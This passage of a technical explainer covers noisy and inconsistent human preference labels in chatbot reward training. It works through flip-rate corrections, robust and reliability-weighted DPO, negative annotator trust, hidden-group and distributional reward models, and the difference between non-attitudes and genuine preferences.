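Suppose 65% of labels favour A and the flip rate is 0.2. Then p is 0.45/0.6, or 75%, and the reward gap in the logistic model is 1.10. Ignoring the flips would give an estimate of 0.62. Guessing is a special case. An annotator who guesses on one label in five has a flip rate of 0.1, because half of the guesses match the preferred answer.

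Subtracting one half from both sides of the first equation shows what happens to the order of the answers:

observed rate − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

If e is below one half, the observed rate is on the same side of 50% as the true rate, so enough labels will put A and B in the right order without any correction. At one half, the labels carry no information about the order, and above it, enough labels will put A and B in the wrong order.

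A learner can rank the options correctly and still choose the wrong one, because flips, like guesses, shrink large gaps more than small ones. With a flip rate of 0.2, a gap of 1.10 appears as 0.62, a bit over half its size, but a gap of 3 appears as 1.22, well under half. Suppose A is better than B by 3, B is better than C by 1.10, and a gamble yields A 30% of the time and C otherwise. On the true rewards, the gamble is better than B because the chance of A is above 27%. On rewards learned without correcting for flips, the chance would have to be above 34%, so the learner chooses B.

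The formula also predicts part of Wu's result. Very small gaps should halve when 25% of labels are reversed, and a gap of 3 should halve at 15%. The small model's 16.3% is within this range, but the large model's 32.6% is above it. The large model's scores may not have converged after one pass through the data.

### When flips are unequal

The order is safe only if labels for A and labels for B flip equally often. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer A. Because of a badly placed button, those who prefer A record B 30% of the time, while those who prefer B record A only 10% of the time. The observed rate for A is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 46%, and B appears to be better. More than two thirds of annotators would have to prefer A for it to appear better. This is a systematic error, so more labels would not correct it.

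Rankings can also go wrong when flips are equally common in both directions but more common on some pairs than on others. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B, and 60% prefer a new answer, D, to B. The true gaps are 1.10 and 0.41, so A is better than D. If 40% of the labels comparing A with B are reversed and no other labels are, A's observed rate falls to 55% and its gap to 0.20. A and D both still rank above B, but D now ranks above A. Correcting both pairs with one average flip rate would not restore the right order.

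### Learning the flip rate

A learner cannot infer the flip rate from the labels on a single pair alone, however many there are. An observed preference rate of 65% could come from a true rate of 65% with no flips, 75% with a flip rate of 20%, or 100% with a flip rate of 35%.

One source is repeated labels, where several annotators judge the same pairs. Suppose each pair has a right answer and annotators err independently. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of pairs that annotators 1 and 2 get right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives:

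2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

Three annotators provide three such equations for three unknowns. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. The positive square root gives an accuracy of 90% for annotator 1, and 80% and 70% for annotators 2 and 3. This calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer to any pair. But the negative square root fits the same agreement rates, and it gives accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

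*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to chatbot training. The method estimates the likely true preference for each pair, uses these estimates to calculate how often each annotator gives each label when another is correct, and repeats the two steps. It drops pairs it classifies as ties. Its weakness is that it assumes annotators err independently, so annotators who make the same mistakes will look reliable. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds that subjective preferences often have no right answer.

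The flip rate, e, can also be estimated from the ceiling that flips put on agreement. In the logistic model without flips, the rate at which annotators choose the better answer approaches 100% as that answer becomes clearly better. With flips, the rate can't rise above 1 − e, so if it levels off at 95% on the most clear-cut pairs, the flip rate is 5%. Close pairs don't help with this estimate, because a true rate of 50% stays at 50% whatever the flip rate is.

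Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, used this approach on 3,504 labels from researchers who compared diagrams of how electrons behave in crystals. Most pairs had only one label, so the team fitted a reward model to identify clear-cut pairs, then estimated a flip rate of about 5% on pairs left out of the fitting. To check the method, they generated labels from a numerical score and reversed 5%, 10% and 20% of them. The estimates were 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%, so the method was least accurate at the highest flip rate.

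About 21% of the researchers' choices contradicted the numerical score, which is too many for the estimated 5% flip rate to explain. Okabe and colleagues concluded that the researchers were applying a criterion that the score lacked. However, the 95% ceiling on agreement may not come from mistakes, because agreement would also level off there if one annotator in twenty sincerely had the opposite taste.

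The third source is a small set of labels that the developer trusts. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set for feedback on single answers, such as a like or a dislike. It allows separate flip rates for good and bad answers, and both can vary from one answer to the next. Noisy labels alone generally can't determine so many rates, so the researchers kept 5% of the training data clean.

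A small network predicts the two flip rates for each answer, and a formula like the one above turns the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones. The method then matches these estimates with the clean labels in the way that gives the lowest total penalty. The penalty for a match is larger if the labels differ or the answers have different meanings. Training adjusts the predicted flip rates to make this lowest total as small as possible, and the reward model then learns from a loss corrected with those rates.

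In the tests, flips were more common on some answers than on others. The table shows how much of the variation in the clean test labels each reward model explained. A negative number means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | One flip rate for all answers | Separate flip rates for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
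| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Separate rates helped much more than a single rate did. The flips were simulated, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' own ratings, so the results measure how well the method undoes added noise, not how well it finds mistakes already in the data. Pan and colleagues have not yet extended the method to comparisons between two answers.

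### Correcting the loss

Once a developer has a flip rate, training can use it directly. In 2024, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO*, did this for DPO by replacing the loss on each label with:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded label − e × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

When the error rate e is 0.2, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the ordinary loss on the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite label. If the annotator preferred A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. On average, the loss on A has a weight of 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33, which is 1, and the loss on B has a weight of 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33, which is 0. The system therefore trains, on average, as if every label were right.

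An earlier method, conservative DPO, adds the loss on the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This makes the system less confident but moves the estimate further from the truth. If the true rate is 75% and flips have lowered it to 65%, conservative DPO fits a rate of 59%, as though the labels had been through a second round of flips. The estimated gap is then 0.36, compared with 0.62 for ordinary DPO and 1.10 for the corrected loss.

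Correction requires more labels, because the larger weights also magnify chance variation. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of e, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as DPO with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

They tested the method by training a small language model to write positive film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. The reviews scored 0.99 on average, the same as with clean labels. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The test favoured the method because the researchers reversed the labels exactly as it assumes and gave it the correct rate. They suggest that developers with real data choose the rate by trying several values. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) presents another method, which changes how much each pair counts in training and has its own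 parameter that may need tuning.

### Correcting individual labels

Robust DPO treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each label its own weight, w, between 0 and 1:

probability of the recorded label = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Here p is the probability the system gives to the recorded choice. A label with a weight w of 1 is fully trusted, one with a weight of one half has no effect, and one with a weight below one half counts in the opposite direction. The β that Horter and colleagues set for each comparison could not reverse a label in this way. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between updating the weights and updating the system. A penalty keeps w at 1 for any label that the system agrees with or only mildly contradicts.

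There is a limit to what a method like this can find out from one label per pair. Suppose the learner knows the true reward gap, and a flip is as likely as not. Luo and colleagues prove that even the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(|gap|))

Annotators actually prefer the lower-scored response 25% of the time when the score gap is 1.10, and 5% of the time when it is 3. When the gap is small, a surprising label may therefore reflect a real minority preference. If 75% of annotators prefer A and the flip rate is 0.2, then 35% of the labels favour B, and only 43% of those are flips. A learner that reversed every label favouring B on this pair would be wrong 57% of the time.

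The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, with different shares of the labels reversed. Another AI model compared its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO without added reversals, so a 50% win rate means the two were judged equally good.

| Method | No added flips | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
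| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO, given the flip rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the flip rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Reliability-weighted DPO did much better than robust DPO without being given the flip rate, but it may not have succeeded by finding the reversed labels. It lowered the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the unreversed ones, and at least half of the labels it down-weighted were unreversed. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method that adjusts each label, spread its corrections evenly over reversed and unreversed labels and did just as well. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added, so some of their advantage may come from fixing errors already in UltraFeedback, or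 from a general effect of softening the labels.

Simulations with known rewards tested three kinds of flips: random ones, ones that depended on a feature of the answers, and ones confined to clear-cut pairs. With random flips, reliability weighting reduced the overall error in the reward from 0.63 under ordinary DPO to 0.38. Nearly all of this improvement came from restoring the size of the reward. The direction of the reward, meaning the relative value of different features, was off by about 22 degrees under both methods. When flips depended on a feature, the direction was off by 34 degrees under ordinary DPO and 32 with reliability weighting. Reliability weighting did best when flips affected only clear-cut pairs. It found 95% of those flips, and 91% of the labels it marked down were flips.

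### Giving an annotator negative trust

Sometimes the errors come from particular people. One of the contractors who spoke to Cox described deliberately picking the worst answer. An annotator who did this every time would be as informative as a reliable one, provided the learner knew to reverse the labels. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let the learner discover this by giving each annotator a trust value, α, that can be negative:

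P(clip 1 over clip 2) = σ(α × [reward of clip 1 − reward of clip 2])

This is the logistic model with a separate β for each annotator, and with values below zero allowed. The learner estimates the rewards and the trust values together. After each label, an annotator's trust changes in proportion to:

(label − predicted probability) × reward gap

The label is 1 if the annotator picked clip 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner currently estimates that clip 1's reward is 1 higher than clip 2's, and an annotator's trust is zero, so the predicted probability is one half. A vote for clip 1 then raises trust by 0.5, and a vote for clip 2 lowers it by 0.5. If the reward gap stayed at 1, trust would end up at 1.10 for an annotator who picked clip 1 in 75% of votes, 0 for one who guessed, and −1.10 for one who picked it in 25% of votes. Once trust is negative, a vote for clip 2 raises the estimated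 reward of clip 1.

All of this depends on the learner getting the signs of the rewards right. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, just as reversing the signs of the rewards and β does. Hosseini and colleagues rescale the trust values so that their largest absolute value is 1, but this doesn't determine which set of signs is correct.

The starting point determines whether training learns the right rewards or reversed ones. Training begins with every reward at zero and every annotator equally trusted, so the first update counts all votes equally. Suppose three reliable annotators each pick the better clip 75% of the time and a fourth, reversed annotator picks it 25% of the time. The better clip gets 62.5% of the votes, so the rewards start to move in the right direction. The fourth annotator now disagrees with the rewards, so trust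 in that annotator falls and eventually turns negative. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, the better clip gets only 37.5% of the votes. The rewards then move in the wrong direction, and trust in the reliable annotator turns negative instead.

The researchers ran 200 simulations for each mixture of annotators. They counted a run as correct if the learned rewards had a correlation above 0.5 with the true ones.

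| Annotators | Correct when rewards start at zero | Correct when rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting with large random rewards spoils the method because the learner initially trusts whichever annotators happen to agree with those rewards. In further simulations with ten annotators, starting the rewards at zero gave the right result about 99% of the time whenever reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. Annotators who guessed had little effect, so the reliable ones did not need to be a majority of the whole group. When an annotator reversed only some of their choices, the learner mostly ignored them. The contractor who spoke to Cox also described choosing at random, so the learner would probably mostly ignore that contractor too.

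Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with four simulated annotators, one of whom always labelled the worse clip as better. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. A standard method that treats all annotators as equally reliable almost never succeeded, and a method that filters out suspicious labels succeeded about half as often as theirs. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing an annotator who guessed with one who reversed every label raised the score from 263 to 533, because the reversed labels contained information the learner could use. They also tested a version that gives each annotator a flip rate instead of a trust value. It can represent the same three types of annotator, but it learned more slowly and reached a lower score.

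No people took part in these tests, and a real annotator is unlikely to be wrong about everything. A more realistic danger is that most annotators in a group prefer well-written falsehoods while one checks the facts. If most of the data paired such a falsehood with a true answer, the method would give the fact-checker negative trust and count each of their votes for a true answer as a vote for the false one.

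Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside information to determine the direction of the reward, and a small amount can be enough. An annotator who is right 75% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting most of 21 test pairs wrong. A short test would therefore usually show whether to trust that annotator's labels or reverse them, as long as the developer knows the right answers and the test pairs resemble the rest.

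## Disagreement as noise, as difference in values or as absence of opinion

Methods for finding reversed labels and unreliable annotators treat a vote against the majority as a likely mistake. But an annotator who disagrees may want something different from the others, or may have had no opinion and picked an answer only because the page required one.

Annotators often disagree. Those whose judgements trained InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022) agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who compared the persuasiveness of arguments agreed 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 for three people judging 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If both options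 are chosen equally often overall, the InstructGPT figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and the persuasiveness figure to 0.12.

People also disagree with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for replies they had first called much better and 58.6% for those they had called slightly better.

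### Three explanations for a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of labels favour answer A to the bread question and 40% favour B. At least three different populations of annotators could have produced them:

- Everyone is unsure. Each annotator leans slightly towards A and would pick it six times in ten.
- Two groups are certain and opposed. 60% of annotators would always pick A, and 40% would always pick B.
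- Most people have no opinion. 20% of annotators would always pick A, and the other 80% pick at random, which adds 40 percentage points to each side.

In all three populations, two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the agreement rate can't tell them apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that nothing else in the labels can either, if each label comes from an anonymous annotator who had to choose. They describe the responses to a question with three numbers. The average leaning, μ, runs from −1 if everyone picks B to 1 if everyone picks A. Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance between annotators' own leanings. The last number, α, is the share of responses that would be "no preference" if annotators could give that answer. Forced choices determine μ, but α and τ can take any non-negative values that satisfy:

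α ≤ 1 − |μ|

τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

A 60/40 split between two responses can come from noise, from a difference in values or from absence of opinion. If choosing the first response scores +1 and choosing the second scores −1, the mean score μ is 0.2 in all three cases. The cases differ in τ, the variance between annotators' expected scores, and in α, the share of annotators who are indifferent. If every annotator is unsure and picks the first response 60% of the time, τ and α are both 0. If 60% of annotators always pick the first response and 40% always pick the second, τ is 0.96 and α is 0. If 80% are indifferent and pick at random while the other 20% always pick the first, τ is 0.16 and α is 0.8.

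A developer might average out disagreement that is noise, train a separate chatbot for each group when their values differ, and ask a better question when people have no opinion. Saravanan and colleagues show that if two populations produce the same labels but call for different responses, any procedure that uses only those labels will choose wrongly at least half the time for one of them.

### What one reward model learns from several groups

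A standard reward model gives each answer a single score in all three cases. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context", such as who the annotator was or which instructions they followed. They prove that the logistic fit described earlier, which ranks answers by average win rate, pools all these contexts and gives the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count.

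The answer with the highest average win rate may not bring people the most benefit on average. In one example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but does much greater harm to students who need the grant.

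*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives a numerical example. Everyone values one answer at 0.5. 90% of people value a second answer at 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and value it at −10. If choices follow a logistic model, the second answer wins 56% of comparisons, although its average value is −0.1.

As in the earlier example with answer D, a third answer can also reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose half the people asking about bread are experienced bakers and half are beginners. The rewards in this table come from another example in the same paper, and the win rates follow from the logistic model:

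| Answer | Reward for experienced bakers | Reward for beginners | Average reward | Win rate with two answers | Average win rate with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short diagnosis | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 49.8% | 67.7% |
| Step-by-step guide | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 50.2% | 56.8% |
| Link to a cookbook | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | – | 25.5% |

The guide always has the highest average reward, but the reward model ranks the diagnosis first once the dataset includes the link. The link beats the guide 37% of the time and the diagnosis only 14%. Beginners' enthusiasm for the guide hardly affects the ranking, because they would choose it almost as often if its reward were 6 instead of 9.

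Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count depends on where an answer falls in each person's own ranking, so it tends to underweight very strong preferences. *The Sign Estimator* makes a similar criticism of standard training and proposes another way to combine labels. Underweighting strong preferences is sometimes useful, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme ones could be dangerous. The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. For example, a beginner who wants the guide to win could claim to prefer the link over the diagnosis.

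Ranking answers by win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average reward if people's rewards vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. But no method can recover the ranking by average reward in every case from comparisons alone. Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 and 40% prefer B by 1, so A has the higher average. If the 40% preferred B by 10 instead, B would have the higher average, but annotators who never made errors would give the same labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* concludes that learning the average reward requires more information about the annotators.

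### Reward models that output a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. One version gives a mean and a standard deviation, and predicts choices with the same formula as Fang and colleagues' model, in which an answer's perceived quality varies. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons. A statistic called r² measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest is variation in the scores of the same answer, which the researchers attribute to hidden context.

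They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models did not receive information about which standard applied to each pair. In the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the combined data. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data mixed two standards.

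The researchers also scored replies to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. The version with a fixed list of scores did so 32.1% of the time when they compared replies by average score, but only 13.4% when they compared them by the 1st percentile, a score near the bottom of each reply's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

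A wide range of scores for an answer shows that judgements of it vary, but not why. Siththaranjan and colleagues count one person's random errors as hidden context too, so these errors can also widen the range. A developer who always favoured answers whose lowest score is high could therefore penalise an answer just because people found it hard to judge.

### Finding hidden groups

If the disagreement comes from groups, a developer may want to learn what each group prefers. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove that this can be impossible when each person makes only one comparison. In their model, a person's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's known features. Suppose warmth is the only feature, and half of people give it a weight of w while the other half give it −w. Every pair of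 answers then splits the votes 50/50 whatever w is, even if w is zero and nobody cares about warmth.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can distinguish an even split between people who like warmth and people who dislike it from a population that doesn't care about it. Suppose the answers have warmth of 1, 0 and −1, and the weight on warmth, w, is 2. People who like warmth pick these answers 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and people who dislike it pick them 2%, 12% and 87% of the time. Overall, the answers get 44%, 12% and 44% of the votes. If nobody cared about warmth, each would get a third.

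Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general result that choices among three or more options determine how the weights vary across the population, even if each person answers once and names only a favourite. The result assumes an unlimited number of people, rewards that are linear in known features, logistic errors, options with sufficiently varied features and some other mild conditions. The assumption of logistic errors is doubtful when two of the three answers are nearly identical, and a learner could wrongly infer a difference in weights from the resulting split in votes.

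Comparisons can reveal more if the labels are grouped by annotator. Chidambaram and colleagues' training method, EM-DPO, estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each of several types. It then trains one chatbot per type, weighting each label by the probability that its annotator belongs to that type, and repeats both steps. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the accurate answer 80% of the time and the other 40%. An annotator who picks one accurate answer has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type, and one who picks five out of five has a 97% chance. Another algorithm then combines the chatbots into one that minimises the loss to the worst-served group.

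### Answers without an opinion behind them

Training a chatbot for each type makes sense only if the people in it have preferences to serve. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine people's responses. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. They distinguish four kinds of response and recommend a different treatment for each:

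- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to complete the task. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment. It contains some information, but a different wording might have produced a different answer, so developers should improve the question.
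- A *measurement artefact* comes from a problem such as misreading the task. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the person's values or tastes, even if they have not fully made up their mind. Developers should train on it.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings by the same person in two datasets with rating scales of about 100 points. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot replies. The researchers found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had judged very similar material twice, and in 136 of them (19.9%) the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The replies were different in just over half of these 136 pairs, which might explain the different ratings. In 44 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were all the same.

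The researchers read these 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case they called a non-attitude, a person rated the same friendly offer of help in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference because such a reply can seem either balanced or evasive. They classified ratings of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt as an artefact.

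These counts don't show how common each kind of response is, because the researchers examined only inconsistent ratings. Their classification depended on whether they thought anyone could have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of generic exchanges as non-attitudes. Ratings can also change because someone uses the scale differently on another day, which matters less when people compare two replies side by side.

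In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person rated the two versions more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers thought one request was clearly more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases a person rated it more than 15 points lower than the milder one.

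Some of this variation averages out. For two versions of a question about finding flaws in software, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor requests, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and adding annotators would not remove that difference. Either the wording shifted people's ratings in a consistent direction, or people saw a real difference between the requests that the researchers had missed.

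### Whether filtering removes errors or values

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators in PluriHarms reverses the majority's verdict on whether a request is harmful in 18.6% of cases and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13.2 points is the difference between the average rating from the more consistent half of annotators and that from the less consistent half. If the halves contributed equally, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

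The researchers determined the verdicts by repeatedly drawing samples of five annotators. Compared with samples from the whole group, samples from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 requests, and samples from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the 18.6% includes both sets of changes, filtering out the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts.

It is also unclear whether the people they filtered out were inconsistent. The measure does not use repeated questions. It divides requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computes for each person and theme:

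inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of the person's ratings

Suppose one annotator rates every request about self-harm at about 90 and every request about finance at about 10. The ratings hardly vary within each theme, so this annotator's score is near 0. A second annotator considers what each request asks for and gives ratings from 5 to 95 in both themes. The second annotator's score is near 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But this annotator might give exactly the same ratings a month later, and has arguably thought harder about each request.

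Filtering by this measure could therefore remove people who believe that a sensitive topic does not by itself make a request harmful. The less consistent half gave lower harm ratings, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness, but it could equally mean that permissive people make more distinctions within a theme.

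Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence against a hidden group is that age, sex, race, education, income, political views, the importance of religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the inconsistency among 97 annotators. Scores were also spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators. These results make it unlikely that filtering would mainly remove one demographic group. But people with the same view of harm can come from every demographic group. The average harm rating, which is closer to a measure of values than any of these characteristics, was strongly related to inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting by such measures improves reward models.

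### Unstable choices as weak preferences

Even when someone really does change their answer to the same question, the answers may be worth keeping. The logistic model already allows for weak preferences. It assigns a reward gap of 1.10 to a person who picks A three times out of four, and a gap of zero to someone with no opinion. On this view, a developer needs no special category for non-attitudes, because random choices cancel out. Deleting every unstable answer would also make the remaining preferences look stronger than they are.

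The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fit this view, since people changed their minds more often about replies they had called only slightly better. But with 75 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers kept only the "much better" judgements for testing their reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on weak preferences can be right. They object that a choice rate of 75% can also come from something the chatbot should not learn, such as a tendency to pick whichever answer appears first. Random choices by some annotators also shrink the estimated reward gap, as guesses do. In the population where 80% have no opinion, everyone who cares prefers A, but the fitted gap is only 0.41. A developer might then give up A for a small improvement elsewhere, leaving the people who care much worse off.

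### Asking again and asking differently

A developer can distinguish the three populations behind the 60/40 split by asking some annotators the same question twice and letting others answer "no preference":

| Result | Everyone is unsure | Two groups are certain | Most have no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different annotators agree | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| One annotator gives the same answer twice | 52% | 100% | 60% |
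| Annotators answer "no preference" when they can | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which annotators agree with themselves when a question is repeated, minus the rate at which they agree with one another, always equals τ/2. Repeating the question is not enough to identify people without opinions, because the 60% in the table would also appear if all the annotators had opinions and half picked A 80% of the time while the other half picked it 40% of the time. A "no preference" option would show whether annotators have opinions, but it can't distinguish annotators who are unsure from two groups who are sure of different answers. In simulations, only repeating the question and offering this option together reliably identified the right response to disagreement.

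The proof assumes that a person's two choices are independent apart from their underlying preference, that people without opinions choose at random, and that these people say they have no opinion when they can. Someone who remembers their first choice may repeat it to be consistent, although most people in Wu's experiment did not object to a false record of their own choice. A person with no opinion who always picks the first response on the screen would also seem certain. Showing the two responses in the opposite order reveals this habit, because the person then switches from A to B.

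Rewording the question can reveal constructed preferences. If annotators pick A when told to choose the more useful answer and B when told to choose the one that would help more, the wording is influencing their choice. Purely random errors would not produce a consistent shift from A to B, and people with firm preferences would give the same answer to both versions.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. For a project with 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, the rate at which an annotator agrees with themselves has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. This is enough to identify annotators who answer almost at random, but not to rank the others precisely.

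Annotators who pass all these checks may still disagree about what the question means. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Repeating the question can't detect this, so Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical comparisons between groups. A developer could also replace "helpful" with "informative" and ask again. If the two annotators now choose the same answer, they had been applying different definitions, and training a separate chatbot for each would be a mistake.

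## Errors that most annotators share

A developer can use repeated questions and a "no preference" option to learn why annotators disagree, but these don't help with an error that nearly everyone makes, because such an error produces agreement. If annotators all pick a long answer because it looks thorough, they agree as often as they would if it were better, and someone who overlooks the padding today will probably overlook it when asked again next week.

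### What the labels leave open

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, worked out which part of a bias the labels reveal. In their model, an answer either has some attribute, such as being long, or lacks it. Annotator k adds a personal bonus, b_k, to every answer that has it:

P(annotator k picks A over B) = σ(r_A + b_k·d_A − r_B − b_k·d_B)

Here d is 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for one without it. If both answers are long, the bonuses cancel.

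Suppose three annotators compare long and short answers with the same content, and pick the long one 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. Their log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and many explanations fit, including these:

| True value of length | Bias of annotator 1 | Bias of annotator 2 | Bias of annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 |
| 0.88 | −0.47 | −0.03 | 0.51 |
| 1.39 | −0.98 | −0.54 | 0 |

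In the top row, length has no value and every annotator is biased towards it, while in the bottom row, length is valuable and two annotators undervalue it. In every row, annotator 3's bias towards length is 0.98 higher than annotator 1's. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, the differences between annotators' biases are identifiable if a chain of shared comparisons links all the annotators, but the average bias is not.

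The annotators' average bias distorts the learned reward because a reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not who judged them. A bonus that everyone gives to long answers depends only on the answer, so it can become part of the reward. No single reward can include the individual deviations from that average, since they vary by annotator. An ordinary learner would pool the three annotators' labels, in which the long answer wins 70% of the time, and assign length a reward of 0.85.

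Shared working conditions might produce a bias of this kind. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that long exposure to distressing material could shift what annotators reward, for instance towards answers that offer immediate emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same strain, averaging their labels would not remove the shift, and agreement checks would not catch it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measurements, and they note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers.

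### Confident, long and agreeable answers

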